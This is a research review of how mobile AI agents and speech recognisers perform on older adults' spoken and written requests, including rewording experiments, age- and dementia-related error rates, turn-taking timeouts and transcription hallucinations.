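| Clear and explicit | 18 | 5 → 9 | 22 | 3 → 7 | 22 |
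| Under-specification | 38 | 16 → 23 | 18 | 10 → 18 | 21 |
| Indirect speech | 19 | 6 → 12 | 32 | 5 → 9 | 21 |
| Referential ambiguity | 13 | 5 → 10 | 38 | 5 → 7 | 15 |
| Disfluency or correction | 12 | 5 → 7 | 17 | 0 → 5 | 42 |
| The last four together | 82 | 32 → 52 | 24 | 20 → 39 | 23 |

Rewriting helped the clear requests almost as much as the vague, indirect and hesitant ones. The clear requests gained 22 points with both models, while the other 82 gained 24 points with one and 23 with the other. If vague, indirect and hesitant wording had caused the failures, the clear requests should have gained hardly anything. They also had lower completion rates before rewriting. AutoGLM completed 28% of them and 39% of the rest, and Qwen3-VL-Flash completed 17% and 24%.

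The clear requests may have been for harder tasks. The agents still did worse on them than on the other requests after rewriting had made every request explicit (50% against 63% for AutoGLM, and 39% against 48% for Qwen3-VL-Flash). Harder tasks would explain why the clear requests had low scores before rewriting, but not why rewriting raised those scores.

One possible reason is that the rewrites did more than remove the features on the list. A request can be clear to a person without naming the app or the menu, and a version that names them gives the agent information it would otherwise have to work out. Where the original left out a detail, a fully explicit version has to add it, as in the diary study. The judge may also have contributed, since success would have been easier to assess if it too received the rewritten instruction.

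With only 18 tasks, the true gain for clear requests could plausibly be close to zero or above 40 points, so the result doesn't rule out a special benefit for unclear wording. The figures for the other categories are no more certain. Rewriting seemed to help AutoGLM most with words like "this" and Qwen3-VL-Flash most with disfluency, but each group had only 12 or 13 tasks, so the difference may be just noise.

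The experiment shows that these two agents were sensitive to wording, but not that this sensitivity has anything to do with age.

### Why AutoGLM failed

Zhan and colleagues also assigned a main cause to each of AutoGLM's 63 failures in the live part. They attributed 36 (57%) to misunderstanding the request or trying something the phone didn't allow, and 21 (33%) to losing track of a multi-step plan. In four cases the agent assumed an app, account or permission that wasn't there, and in two it tapped the wrong spot or produced a faulty command.

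The largest category combines two different problems. In one kind of failure, AutoGLM treated the complaint about the sound as a question to answer. In another, it kept searching for a function that was unavailable to it. Rewording the instruction would help only with the first. The published counts don't separate the two, so the 57% is an upper limit on how often AutoGLM misunderstood people.

Planning failures included skipping a necessary step, repeating a completed one, and continuing after reaching the goal. These errors have little obvious connection to how people speak.

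A further analysis of AutoGLM's results supports the same conclusion. The researchers correlated each feature of an instruction with success. The correlation was −0.12 for indirect speech, −0.15 for leaving out words, −0.16 for greater length and +0.26 for asking for information rather than asking the agent to change something. Squaring these figures shows that each feature of wording accounts by itself for about 1 to 3% of the variation in success, and information requests for about 7%. The type of request predicted success better than its wording, although neither predicted it well.

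The features also overlap. Complaints about small print and quiet sound are both indirect and requests to change a setting, and AutoGLM was worse at changing settings than at looking things up. Part of the drop in performance that seems to come from indirectness may therefore come from having to use the settings menu.

### The same request, put less directly

*Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on indirect requests, though it has no age groups. The researchers took requests from three existing tests of email and office assistants and had a language model reword each request in ten styles. Automatic checks rejected versions that asked for something different. Two of the researchers then read 120 of the remaining versions in the more distinctive styles and agreed in every case about whether the meaning was unchanged. This design keeps the information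 constant, which the ElderBench rewrites may not have done.

With GPT-5.6 Terra, a 2026 OpenAI model, indirect wording did damage in all three tests:

- Accuracy in answering questions from an email archive fell by 3 points, from 93%.
- Success in email tasks on a simulated office system fell by 11 points, from 91%.
- Success in conversations that required the agent to use several tools fell by 22 points, from 53%.

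The agents mostly left out actions the task required, and did not take noticeably more wrong ones. Omissions can be harder for users to spot than wrong actions, because the assistant may reply fluently and leave the job half done.

Formal requests, like indirect ones, also caused trouble. They lowered the agents' scores by 12 to 14 points, and the share of office-task runs in which the agent did nothing rose from 0.4% to 12.2%. Wordy requests made no reliable difference in either agent test. That is mildly encouraging for people who write like the diary participants, although a language model invented the chatter used to pad the requests in this study.

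Making the requests more direct brought no clear gain on any of the tests, as one would expect if they were already plain. This makes the 22-point gain for ElderBench's clear requests look odd. Either the requests labelled clear were less clear to an agent, or the rewrites added useful information, or the gain was due to chance, as there were only 18 tasks.

Leaving out details is different from hinting. *AmbiBench* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents phone tasks at four levels of clarity. For one task, the most detailed version spells out each step of buying a fish burger meal with a medium Coke Zero and no ice, while the least detailed is "Order a hamburger meal." AutoGLM completed 65% of tasks at the most detailed level and none at the least detailed.

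The zero is partly a result of the study's design. Sun and colleagues made sure that every missing detail differed from the app's default setting, so an agent could not succeed by accepting the defaults. ElderBench does not do this, and AutoGLM completed 16 of its 38 under-specified requests (42%) without rewriting, a higher rate than for the clear requests. Many people who leave out a detail may not care about it, or may be happy with the default. A benchmark will therefore overstate the problem if it treats every omission as an obstacle, but if it accepts any plausible result, it will miss failures where the person had an unstated preference, such as a drink without ice.

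### What the benchmark leaves out

ElderBench gives the agent one instruction and no way to ask a question. Zhan and colleagues defend this by saying that participants tended to express needs one at a time and that most phone agents work from a single instruction. But an agent that would sensibly have asked "Which number?" has to guess, and the test cannot measure how much follow-up questions help or how much unnecessary ones annoy users. *iPrefBench* (2026) found that agents asked more unnecessary questions when they had an explicit phase for clarification.

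The 249 instructions come from only 28 people, an average of about nine each, so one person's phrasing can appear many times. Twenty of the 28 were women, and all were Chinese speakers. Their experience with smartphones ranged from one year to more than ten, but the researchers don't report whether newer users' requests failed more often. That comparison would have helped to distinguish the effects of age from those of inexperience. Participants spoke to an interviewer and the agents received text, so the results leave out any errors that speech recognition would have added.

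ElderBench also lacks results for newer models that score higher on MobileWorld. In late 2025, the best score that Kong and colleagues reported for MobileWorld's ordinary tasks was 55.6%. By October 2026, *Trace2World* (2026) listed 70.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 74.4% for Kimi-K3 and 82.1% for Qwen-UI-Agent. It listed 43.9% for a larger version of GUI-Owl-1.5, the specialised phone agent with the best overall score in ElderBench. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* gives a score of 92.2% on a related test, MobileWorld-Real.

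They would probably do much better on it, since a third of AutoGLM's live failures came from poor planning, and long tasks like MobileWorld's require planning. It is less certain whether they would understand people better. *KnowU-Bench* (2026) reports that agents which do well on clear instructions do much worse when a request is vague and depends on the user's preferences. In the study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra was the strongest of three models on plainly worded requests, but in the tool-using conversations its performance fell the most when the wording became indirect.

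## Speech recognition tested across age groups

ElderBench gave its phone agents text, so its scores don't reflect speech recognition errors. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026) found that published tests consistently show recognisers doing worse with children but give conflicting results for older adults. One likely reason is that few studies cover the whole age range. A comparison of nine recognisers from April 2026 includes no results for anyone over 65, while studies of people over 75 tend to include no young people.

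### Counting the errors

The usual measure is word error rate, which is (S + D + I) / N. S is the number of words the recogniser replaces, D is the number it leaves out, I is the number it adds, and N is the number of words the person said.

Word error rate counts every wrong word equally, however much the mistake affects the speaker. If a man says "Please set an alarm for seven" and the recogniser writes "eleven" for "seven", one of the six words is wrong, so the error rate is 17%, and he oversleeps. Writing "the alarm" for "an alarm" would give the same rate but still set the alarm for the right time.

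Added words can be especially harmful in short commands. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "delete" becoming "delete all". Added words can also push the error rate above 100%. *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?* (van Dijk, Kuiper and colleagues, 2025), a study of a Dutch chatbot, describes an older person saying "gaat wel" ("it's okay"), which one version of OpenAI's Whisper recogniser transcribed as a ten-word sentence thanking viewers for watching. Two wrong words and eight added ones make ten errors for two spoken words, an error rate of 500%. Whisper learned partly from video subtitles, which probably explains the phrase.

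For Chinese, researchers usually count characters instead of words, so Chinese and English error rates are not directly comparable.

### Nine recognisers, two sets of speakers

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine freely available recognisers on about 43,000 English recordings. The recognisers differ in how much they know about language:

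- Wav2Vec2 converts each slice of sound into likely letters. It has no language model, so nothing stops it from writing a non-word.
- Three sizes of Whisper write the transcript piece by piece, using both the sound and the text so far. They learned which words tend to follow one another from 680,000 hours of transcribed speech. This helps with unclear words, but it also lets them write fluent sentences that nobody said.
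- Five newer systems pass the sound to a language model that has already learned from written text. They first compress the sound, and the amount varies: Qwen3-ASR compresses it little, Canary-Qwen more, and Granite-Speech most.

The recordings came from two collections. Fair-Speech, made by Meta, contains voice commands from 593 people in the United States. Common Voice contains recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud. The table gives word error rates for some of the age groups.

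| Recogniser | Fair-Speech, 18–22 | Fair-Speech, 31–45 | Fair-Speech, 46–65 | Common Voice, twenties | Common Voice, fifties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large | 28.5% | 37.7% | 25.7% | 28.4% | 20.6% |
| Whisper-small | 6.8% | 13.4% | 12.8% | 20.4% | 15.3% |
| Whisper-medium | 4.8% | 8.9% | 11.8% | 15.4% | 12.3% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 5.0% | 7.4% | 11.4% | 13.4% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B | 4.3% | 8.2% | 3.2% | 12.6% | 6.8% |
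| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 3.5% | 6.4% | 2.8% | 9.5% | 5.2% |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 4.8% | 8.3% | 5.8% | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| Granite-Speech-2B | 5.3% | 9.7% | 11.4% | 12.0% | 8.2% |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 5.3% | 9.0% | 8.9% | 12.2% | 9.8% |

On Fair-Speech, Whisper-medium got 11.8% of words wrong for people aged 46 to 65 and 4.8% for those aged 18 to 22. If errors were spread evenly, about half of the older group's six-word commands would contain a mistake, compared with a quarter of the younger group's. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B made fewer errors for the older group (2.8%) than for the younger (3.5%). Of the four age groups in Fair-Speech, the oldest had the highest error rate with three of the recognisers, the lowest with another three, and neither with the rest.

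On Common Voice, all nine recognisers did worst with teenagers or people in their twenties. All but the two Qwen models did slightly worse with people in their fifties than with people in their forties. That could be the start of a decline with age, but the paper gives no margins of error for its age groups.

Among the five newer systems, the error rate for people aged 46 to 65 rises with the amount of compression, from about 3% for Qwen to 5.8% for Canary and 9 to 11% for Granite. Ginjala and colleagues propose that compression discards details of pronunciation, which would explain some of their results for accents. It could also explain the results for age. But the systems were also trained on different recordings, and the study can't separate the effect of those recordings from the effect of compression.

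### What else differed between the age groups

Veliche, Huang and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* that they created the Fair-Speech collection by giving people broad prompts, such as asking how they would search for a song, and letting them word their own commands. A 60-year-old and a 20-year-old probably asked for different songs, and a recogniser may transcribe one singer's name more accurately than another's. Ginjala and colleagues, however, treat Fair-Speech as a controlled test in which everyone reads the same sentences.

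The high error rates for Whisper are also in doubt. Veliche and colleagues ran Whisper-small on Fair-Speech and found an error rate of 5.1% for people aged 46 to 65, the lowest of any age group. Ginjala and colleagues report 12.8% for the same model and age group. The two papers differ by only 0.9 to 1.5 points for the three younger groups, so a difference in processing must have affected the oldest group in particular.

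The discrepancy may come from truncated recordings. Whisper processes audio in 30-second segments, and some of the recordings last about a minute. If a test dropped everything after the first segment, the missing words would count as errors, mostly for whichever age group gave the longest answers. This is a guess, since neither paper gives recording length by age. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the 11.8% figure is weak evidence that Whisper transcribes people in their fifties and sixties poorly.

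The age groups may also differ in racial makeup. All nine recognisers did worst with Black speakers. Even Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, the most accurate on Fair-Speech, got 8.5% of their words wrong, compared with 2.8% for White speakers. An age group with more Black speakers would therefore have a higher error rate even if age made no difference.

Herron and colleagues addressed this by comparing Fair-Speech speakers who differed in age but matched on gender, ethnicity, first language and income. With all three recognisers they used, including Whisper-medium, the differences between age groups disappeared. They had expected this, because voices change little in middle age. In their view, a large gap between people aged 40 and 55 is a sign of a flawed comparison.

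Matching leaves few people in each group, so a modest effect could still exist. Veliche and colleagues found that one of Meta's speech recognisers made about 31% more errors for people aged 46 to 65 than for people aged 18 to 22, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. Their analysis allowed for differences between individuals but looked at one characteristic at a time, so ethnicity or gender could explain some of the gap.

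### Income and silence

People earning more than $100,000 a year had the lowest error rate with all nine recognisers. People earning between $50,000 and $100,000, rather than the lowest earners, had the highest with eight of them. For Whisper-small, the rates were 10.6% for the lowest earners, 13.8% for the middle group and 6.4% for the highest earners.

Only 41 of the 593 speakers were in the top group, and Herron and colleagues found no broad effect of income after matching. Ginjala and colleagues don't break down the income results by age, so they provide no evidence about poorer older people in particular.

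Ginjala and colleagues also tested how silence affects speech recognisers, which is relevant because older people pause slightly more often. They inserted a silence at a random point in each recording. The silence lasted 25%, 50% or 75% of the recording's original length. In a typical seven-second command from Fair-Speech, the shortest silence would last just under two seconds.

Whisper and Granite made steadily more errors as the silence grew, while errors from Qwen and Canary barely increased. More than half of the words that Whisper-small added came from repetition loops.

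Error rates rose more for some accents than for others. With the shortest silence, Whisper-small's error rate on Common Voice more than quadrupled for African accents but barely changed for Canadian accents. The result for African accents is based on only 51 recordings. With the longest silence, Whisper-large-v3's error rate for speakers from England rose from 7.7% to 30.4%, mostly because the model added words.

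The study doesn't report the effect of silence by age. A random cut can also fall in the middle of a word, whereas people usually pause between words. The experiment does show one way pauses can cause errors, since some recognisers invent text during silence. But Nakamura and colleagues found so few additional long silences in older people's storytelling that age alone would rarely trigger this problem in a short command.

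### The missing speakers

None of these results covers people aged 75. Veliche and colleagues left speakers over 65 out of Fair-Speech because they had too few of them, and the Common Voice results stop at people in their fifties.

In *Elderly-Contextual Data Augmentation via Speech Synthesis for Elderly ASR*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) found 7,480 English recordings by people aged 70 and over in an earlier release of Common Voice. Ginjala and colleagues used only the Common Voice test set, which is much smaller than the whole collection.

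A reliable comparison would need many speakers as well as many recordings, because recording the same people for longer helps only a little. Herron and colleagues calculate that detecting a 10-point difference in error rate takes about 35 people per group, given how much individuals vary. By the same formula, a 5-point difference would take about 140 people per group, and a 2-point difference nearly 900.

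Newer tests have begun to include older voices. *GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes ten hours of older adults' speech in English and ten in Chinese, collected from YouTube, favouring unscripted conversation. Other companies and researchers could use it to compare their systems. The *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* (2026) gives character error rates of 6.3% to 10.5% for seven systems on a test that combines older adults with children, so a system could improve its score by recognising only the children's speech better.

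### Older people in conversation

Van Dijk and colleagues recorded ten Dutch people aged 65 and over talking to a chatbot that asked about their health and daily life. The participants pretended to be someone of a similar age so that they wouldn't reveal private information. For comparison, the researchers used 200 recordings of Dutch people aged 60 and over reading aloud for Common Voice.

The best recogniser, Whisper-large-v3, had an error rate of 12% in the chatbot conversations and 4% on the read sentences. Voxtral, a newer competitor, had 17% and 5%. These figures count a missing "uh", comma or capital letter as an error. Without those, the rates fall to 6% for Whisper and 9% for Voxtral in conversation, and to 3% and 4% on read sentences. About half of the errors counted in conversation would therefore make no difference to a chatbot.

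The figures are rough because they come from only 11 minutes of conversation. Whisper-large-v3 may also have had an advantage, because it produced the first draft of the reference transcripts, which a researcher then corrected. Any mistakes he missed would count as correct.

Both sets of speakers were older, so the difference between them reflects the effect of conversation more than that of age. The closest thing to an age comparison is between the older readers and all Dutch readers in Common Voice. Whisper-large-v3 had an error rate of 4% for both groups, while Voxtral had 5% for the older readers and 6% for all readers. Dutch read aloud by older people is apparently no harder for these systems to recognize.

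Other results confirm that conversation is harder to recognise than read speech. Tay and colleagues tested seven recognisers on English speech without selecting for age. The average error rate was 4.1% for read sentences and 19.9% for conversation. Very short utterances had error rates between 39% and 74%. The worst mistakes in the Dutch study were also on short replies, such as "goedemiddag" ("good afternoon"), which one system transcribed as "poet hem in oranje" ("loot him in orange"). A chatbot that asks older people questions and gets one-word answers will have this problem, as it would with speakers of any age.

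Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) report the highest error rates for older speakers, in *SeniorTalk*, a collection of conversations between 202 Mandarin speakers aged 75 to 85. The speakers talked in pairs about topics such as health, pets and retirement, in quiet rooms at care facilities. The largest version of Whisper got 57.7% of characters wrong. Paraformer, a recogniser trained on 60,000 hours of Chinese, got 14.9% wrong on the same recordings. The speakers' age can't explain this fourfold difference between the systems, so many of Whisper's errors must come from how it handles this kind of Chinese.

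SeniorTalk has no younger speakers, but tests by Tay and colleagues allow a rough comparison. The seven recognisers they tested had an average error rate of 39.5% on a selection from SeniorTalk and 14.6% on Chinese conversations not chosen for age. This is the clearest sign in these studies that recognisers do worse with older speakers, because the language, the systems and the general style of speech are the same in both tests.

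Regional accents could explain the gap, though. The same seven recognisers averaged 44.1% on Mandarin speakers with regional accents, who were reading aloud. SeniorTalk's speakers come from 16 provinces, and many have an accent. Tay and colleagues tried to select recordings in which age was the main difficulty, but it is hard to separate the effects of age and accent by ear. When the SeniorTalk team trained a recogniser on their own data, its error rate was 20.7% for speakers with no accent, 33.0% for those with a light one and 64.3% for those with a heavy one. Younger people in the same provinces may have weaker accents, in which case the gap would be partly a cohort effect. Some participants may also have had dementia, which *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) links to lower accuracy in Whisper.

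Tay and colleagues also report error rates of 0.2% to 2.9% for English speakers aged 50 and over. These speakers were reading sentences aloud and could be 25 years younger than the youngest in SeniorTalk, so the low rates don't show that English recognisers handle older speakers better than Chinese ones do.

*WildElder* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence of how recognition accuracy varies within old age, using Mandarin speech from online videos of people aged 70 to 95. The most accurate recogniser had a character error rate of 12.9% at ages 70 to 75 and 12.8% at 80 to 85, but 20.1% at 85 to 90 and 24.4% at 90 to 95.

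A sharp decline after 85 is plausible, but the oldest group has only 30 utterances, which could come from one or two people. Annotators also estimated ages partly from how people looked and sounded. If they placed people with weaker voices in older groups, error would appear to rise with age even if it depended only on the voice. The difference in error rate between men (16.9%) and women (10.4%) was larger than any difference between the ages of 70 and 85.

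Whisper-medium had a character error rate of 23.4% on these videos and 60.5% on SeniorTalk. Both collections contain older Mandarin speakers, so a single error rate for "older people" would mean very little.

### Training on older voices

If speech recognisers do badly on older voices because their training data includes few older speakers, further training on such voices should help. The table shows character error rates before and after this training, except in the last row, which shows word error rates.

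| Speakers | Recogniser | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin, 75–85, conversation | Largest Whisper | 57.7% | 23.8% |
| Mandarin, 75–85, conversation | Paraformer | 14.9% | 14.4% |
| Mandarin, 70–95, online videos | Whisper-medium | 23.4% | 16.1% |
| Mandarin, 70–95, online videos | Conformer-WenetSpeech | 16.4% | 13.5% |
| Korean, 75 and over | Whisper-large-v3 | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| English, 70 and over, read aloud | Whisper-large-v3 | 4.1% | 2.2% |

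The gains from training are largest where the recogniser started out worst. Whisper did worse on SeniorTalk after training than Paraformer did without it. For a company with Chinese customers, choosing a suitable recogniser would matter more than collecting recordings of older speakers. Training also adapts a system to the accents, topics and microphones in the recordings, so not all of the improvement comes from adapting to older voices.

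The last two rows are from Lee and colleagues, who used artificial speech to make up for the shortage of recordings. They had GPT-5 turn each transcript from real older speakers into "a sentence frequently used by elderly people". A speech generator then read the new sentences in voices modelled on eight older speakers, and the researchers trained Whisper on the real and artificial recordings together.

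They also tested simpler versions of the method in English. Generating artificial speech from the original sentences reduced the error rate from 4.1% to 3.1%. Having a language model write new sentences without instructions about older people reduced it to 2.7%, and asking for sentences typical of older people reduced it to 2.2%. Most of the gain therefore came from having more speech and more varied sentences.

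The extra half a point for older people's supposed style is very uncertain because the English test has only 299 recordings. At roughly ten words each, half a point is about 15 words. GPT-5 also relied on stereotypes, changing "children" to "grandchildren" and beginning sentences with "Back in my day". One rewrite of "We speak of them only to children" adds that the stories are old and that this is "just like always".

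The paper doesn't mention keeping each person's recordings in either the training set or the test set, so Whisper may have trained on some of the voices in the test. If so, the results would overstate how well it would work for a new customer. The Korean results are less dependable than the English ones because the paper describes 100,000 recordings lasting 10 hours in total, or about a third of a second each, which can't be right.

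Training on older voices doesn't guarantee better recognition. Van Dijk and colleagues tested a version of Whisper that other researchers had trained on older Dutch speakers. Not counting fillers and punctuation, it got 14% of words wrong in the chatbot conversations, compared with 6% for the standard Whisper-large-v3. They don't establish why, but further training on a narrow set of recordings can reduce a model's general ability.

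A recogniser can also adapt to the individual speaker. *Decoding while Adapting* (2026) proposes one that uses the audio and text of a person's earlier speech to interpret what they say next. This suits older people, whose voices vary widely, and it doesn't require anyone to decide what an older person sounds like. However, a clinic might be reluctant to store patients' recordings.

### When a language model reads the transcript

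A transcript with errors may still be good enough for its purpose. *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and colleagues, May 2026) tested this with recordings of 111 people in Scotland describing their lives during the COVID-19 lockdown. Each participant had completed a standard questionnaire that gives separate scores from 0 to 21 for anxiety and depression. Three language models estimated these scores, first from accurate transcripts and then from Whisper transcripts with word error rates of 8.6% to 10.1%.

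The transcription errors made little difference to two of the models, Phi-4 and Gemma-2-9B, whose estimates moved by an average of one point or less. The estimates of the third, Llama-3.1-8B, moved by 1.5 to 2.1 points and became erratic. Loweimi and colleagues ran each model three times on every transcript and measured how well the runs agreed, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. For Llama's anxiety scores, agreement fell from 0.75 with accurate transcripts to 0.36 with the least accurate ones, and for its depression scores, from 0.82 to 0.38.

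Some transcription errors seemed to improve Phi-4's anxiety estimates. Whisper tends to leave out hesitations, and Phi-4 had been treating "erm" as a sign of anxiety. With the least accurate transcripts, the correlation between its estimates and the questionnaire rose from 0.47 to 0.50, a change small enough to be chance. Phi-4's mistake could still matter for anyone who hesitates a lot, and a more accurate transcript would give it more hesitations to misinterpret.

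The participants were between 21 and 86 years old, with a median age of 62. The paper doesn't give separate results for older people, so it can't show whether recognition errors distort older people's scores more than other people's. The three language models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026. Even with accurate transcripts, the correlations between the models' estimates and the questionnaire were only 0.45 to 0.56, too weak to judge an individual patient's mental health, so inaccurate transcripts were not the main obstacle to screening in this study.

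## Voice commands from people with dementia

Dementia is a loss of memory, thinking and often language severe enough to disrupt daily life. Diseases such as Alzheimer's cause it, and it is not part of normal ageing. Most older people don't have it, so the errors machines make with the speech of people who do don't measure how well machines understand older people in general. Researchers can still use these errors to help identify which features of speech cause them, because dementia makes several of those features more extreme.

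### The same commands from three groups

*Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues, 2026) compares 83 older adults in the United States. Thirty were cognitively normal, 28 had mild cognitive impairment and 25 had dementia. They all read the same commands to an Alexa device over a video call, such as "Alexa, turn the bedroom light on", so differences in wording could not affect the results. Cohn and colleagues then ran recordings of 29 commands through the small and medium versions of Whisper, which fit on a laptop, so patients' recordings don't have to be sent to a company's servers.

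Whisper got 32% of words wrong for people with dementia, 14% for people with mild impairment and 12% for cognitively normal people. After adjustment for age, gender, race, education and experience with voice assistants, dementia added 14 percentage points to the error rate, while mild impairment made no detectable difference (p = 0.87). The mild impairment group is loosely defined, though, because its members qualified through a short cognitive test and had no clinical diagnosis.

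The coefficients imply that dementia added about 22 points to the gap with the small model but only 6 with the medium model, which is three times the small one's size. Both models are old and weak by the standards of late 2026, and the study did not test Alexa's own recogniser, so the 32% figure is a poor guide to how a current assistant would perform.

The gap also depended on the command. Calculated the same way, it was about 25 points for controlling devices ("Alexa, volume 8") and 5 points for reminders and lists. One likely reason is that the device commands are shorter, averaging between four and five words, compared with about eight for the reminders. One misheard word is therefore a larger share of a device command, and the recogniser has less context to guess from. A misheard "Alexa" also counts as an error, although a device that is already listening no longer needs that word.

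Age had no clear effect separate from cognitive status. Errors rose by an estimated 1.4 points per decade of age, with a margin of error from about −2 to +5 points. In a second analysis that left out cognitive status, age did predict errors, which rose by roughly 6 points per decade. The people with dementia averaged 78 years old and the cognitively normal group 71, so this apparent effect of age was probably due to dementia. Researchers who test older speakers without checking for dementia could mistake its effects for those of age.

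### Loudness, roughness and silence

The second analysis looked for features of the voice that went with errors. Three of them did:

- Intensity is how loud the speech is. Quieter speech had more errors.
- Shimmer is how much the loudness varies from one vibration of the vocal cords to the next. A voice with a lot of it sounds rough or hoarse, and had more errors.
- Pause ratio is the share of the recording that is silent. A four-second command with one second of silence has a ratio of 0.25. Recordings with less silence had more errors.

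People with dementia spoke more quietly, with more shimmer and a lower pause ratio. Cohn and colleagues expected the first two results but the opposite of the third, because earlier research links dementia to more pausing. At one point in their discussion section, they get the result backwards and describe fewer pauses as going with fewer errors.

They suggest that most readers paused after "Alexa" and that people with dementia may have left a shorter gap. Slower pronunciation could also explain the finding. People with dementia took longer to say their words, and if the silences stayed the same length, silence would make up a smaller share of the recording. Many long pauses happen when people search for a word, which they don't need to do when reading aloud, so the finding provides very little evidence about pauses in spontaneous speech.

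Each of the three features explains only a small part of the errors. A difference of one standard deviation in any of them was associated with a change of only 1 or 2 points in the error rate, and the link with loudness almost disappeared with the medium model. Because this analysis left out cognitive status, the features could also be markers of dementia without causing errors themselves. To test whether a feature causes errors, researchers would have to alter only that feature in a recording and run it through the model again, as in the inserted-silence tests for pauses.

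### How an assistant decides that someone has finished

Even a perfect speech recogniser will miss part of a command if the assistant stops listening too early. The simplest way to detect the end of a command is with a timer that starts whenever the speaker goes quiet, as after "The sound" in the earlier example. *Triadic Multi-party Voice Activity Projection for Turn-taking in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2025) gives the usual wait as half a second to a second. Someone who does everything at half speed will also pause twice as long, so a timer that suits most people will keep cutting that person off.

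*You have interrupted me again!* (Addlesee and Eshghi, 2024) describes interruptions by voice assistants as a common frustration for people with dementia, who pause longer and more often in conversation. The paper doesn't measure how often these interruptions happen.

The best measurements come from people who stutter. *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (2023) tested Apple's software, which continually estimates how likely it is that the speaker has finished, based on the length of the silence and how plausible the latest word is as an ending. The software stops listening once the estimate passes a threshold. The researchers started with a threshold that cuts off 3% of commands from the general population, then tried higher ones on 41 people with moderate or severe stutters.

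| Threshold chosen to suit | Commands cut off | Median delay after the person finishes |
|---|---|---|
| General population | 23.8% | 0.45 seconds |
| People with a mild stutter | 4.9% | 1.67 seconds |
| People with a moderate stutter | 2.5% | 2.19 seconds |
| People with a severe stutter | 0.8% | 3.10 seconds |

With the usual waiting time, the system cut off more than half the commands of seven of the 41 people who stutter. Waiting an extra 1.2 seconds prevented about four fifths of the cut-offs, and longer waits brought diminishing returns. The trade-off between interrupting and waiting will also apply to people with dementia, but the percentages won't, because most respondents to the same team's survey were under 40 and a stutterer's block is different from a pause to remember a word.

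Being cut off may be a minor problem for older people in general. Mahmood, Wang and Huang (2024), in *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*, put Alexa speakers in 15 homes for four weeks and recorded what people aged 66 to 94 said to them. They turned on a setting that makes Alexa wait longer for people to finish speaking. In 2,552 exchanges, Alexa caught only part of a request 29 times and interrupted once. It heard the words correctly but misunderstood the request 204 times. For instance, many people tried to silence a ringing reminder with "Thank you" or "I got it", and it went on ringing. No participant was listed as having dementia. Nobody tried the speakers with the setting off, so the study can't show how many interruptions it prevented.

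Newer voice systems have not solved the timing problem. Bastani and Modarressi (2026), in *People Making Conversation*, played recorded conversations to several of them and tested how they responded when a speaker paused but hadn't finished. An August 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT Realtime talked during 26% of the pauses when it waited 0.3 seconds and 17% when it waited 0.5. A setting based partly on meaning reduced this to 6%, but through delay rather than better judgement. The system still replied to nearly every pause, but it took about eight seconds, and by then the speaker had usually started again.

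*When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026), a study of Turkish, found a smaller gain from considering the words. A plain timer had to wait 1.38 seconds to keep interruptions to 10% of pauses, and a model that also used the transcript shortened the wait by about a tenth of a second.

### Words nobody said

As the inserted-silence tests showed, pauses can also lead a recogniser to invent text. For *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short recordings through OpenAI's Whisper service in spring 2023. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Whisper invented phrases or whole sentences in 1.7% of the recordings from people with aphasia and 1.2% of the others. One person said "pick the bread and peanut butter", and Whisper added an instruction to dip some sticks in egg wash. About 38% of the transcripts with invented text contained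 something potentially harmful, such as violence or a made-up illness.

Silence took up 41% of the average recording from people with aphasia and 15% of the average recording from people without it. Transcripts of recordings with more silence were more likely to contain invented text, but the link is modest. In the regression, going from 15% to 41% silence raises the estimated odds by a little over a quarter. Koenecke and colleagues suggest that very old people could be affected too, although age made no reliable difference in their data.

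By December 2023, after an update, Whisper invented text for only 12 of the 187 recordings on which it had previously done so. Systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI invented none on the same recordings. Both results look better than they should because the researchers had chosen recordings on which Whisper had failed. Whisper's invented text varied from one run to the next, so some of it would have disappeared without an update, and the other companies' systems might have failed on different recordings.

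In late 2026, some speech recognisers still produce words when nobody is speaking. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, tested several versions of Whisper on ten clips without speech. OpenAI's older Whisper-1 service produced text for all ten, mostly "you" or "Thank you for watching", while OpenAI's newer streaming version produced none. But many companies run older versions themselves. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, found that Whisper-large-v3 produced words for 62% of 42 silent clips.

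One obvious fix is to train the recogniser on sounds that aren't speech, so that it learns to stay quiet, but this can hurt the people it is meant to help. Zolkepli tested a Malaysian version of Whisper trained this way. It wrote words on only 17% of the silent clips, but it also wrote nothing for 58% of clips in which a word or phrase really was repeated, so it could fail people who repeat themselves. Zolkepli got better results by adding artificial recordings of phrases that Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching", so that the model learned to write them only when a voice says them. The share of silent clips on which it wrote words fell to 2.4%, and it recognised more of the real phrases than before.

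Another fix is to remove silence from the recording before it reaches the recogniser. Mansoor and colleagues found that one widely used filter classified whispering as silence. Across 107 people, it raised Whisper's error rate on whispered speech from 11.5% to 38.3%, while a different filter raised it only to 14.4%. Few people whisper to smart speakers, but people with dementia tend to speak quietly. In *WhisperD*, Akinrintoyo, Abdelhalim and Salomons (2025) report that even without such a filter, standard Whisper sometimes returned nothing when a person with dementia spoke in a low voice.

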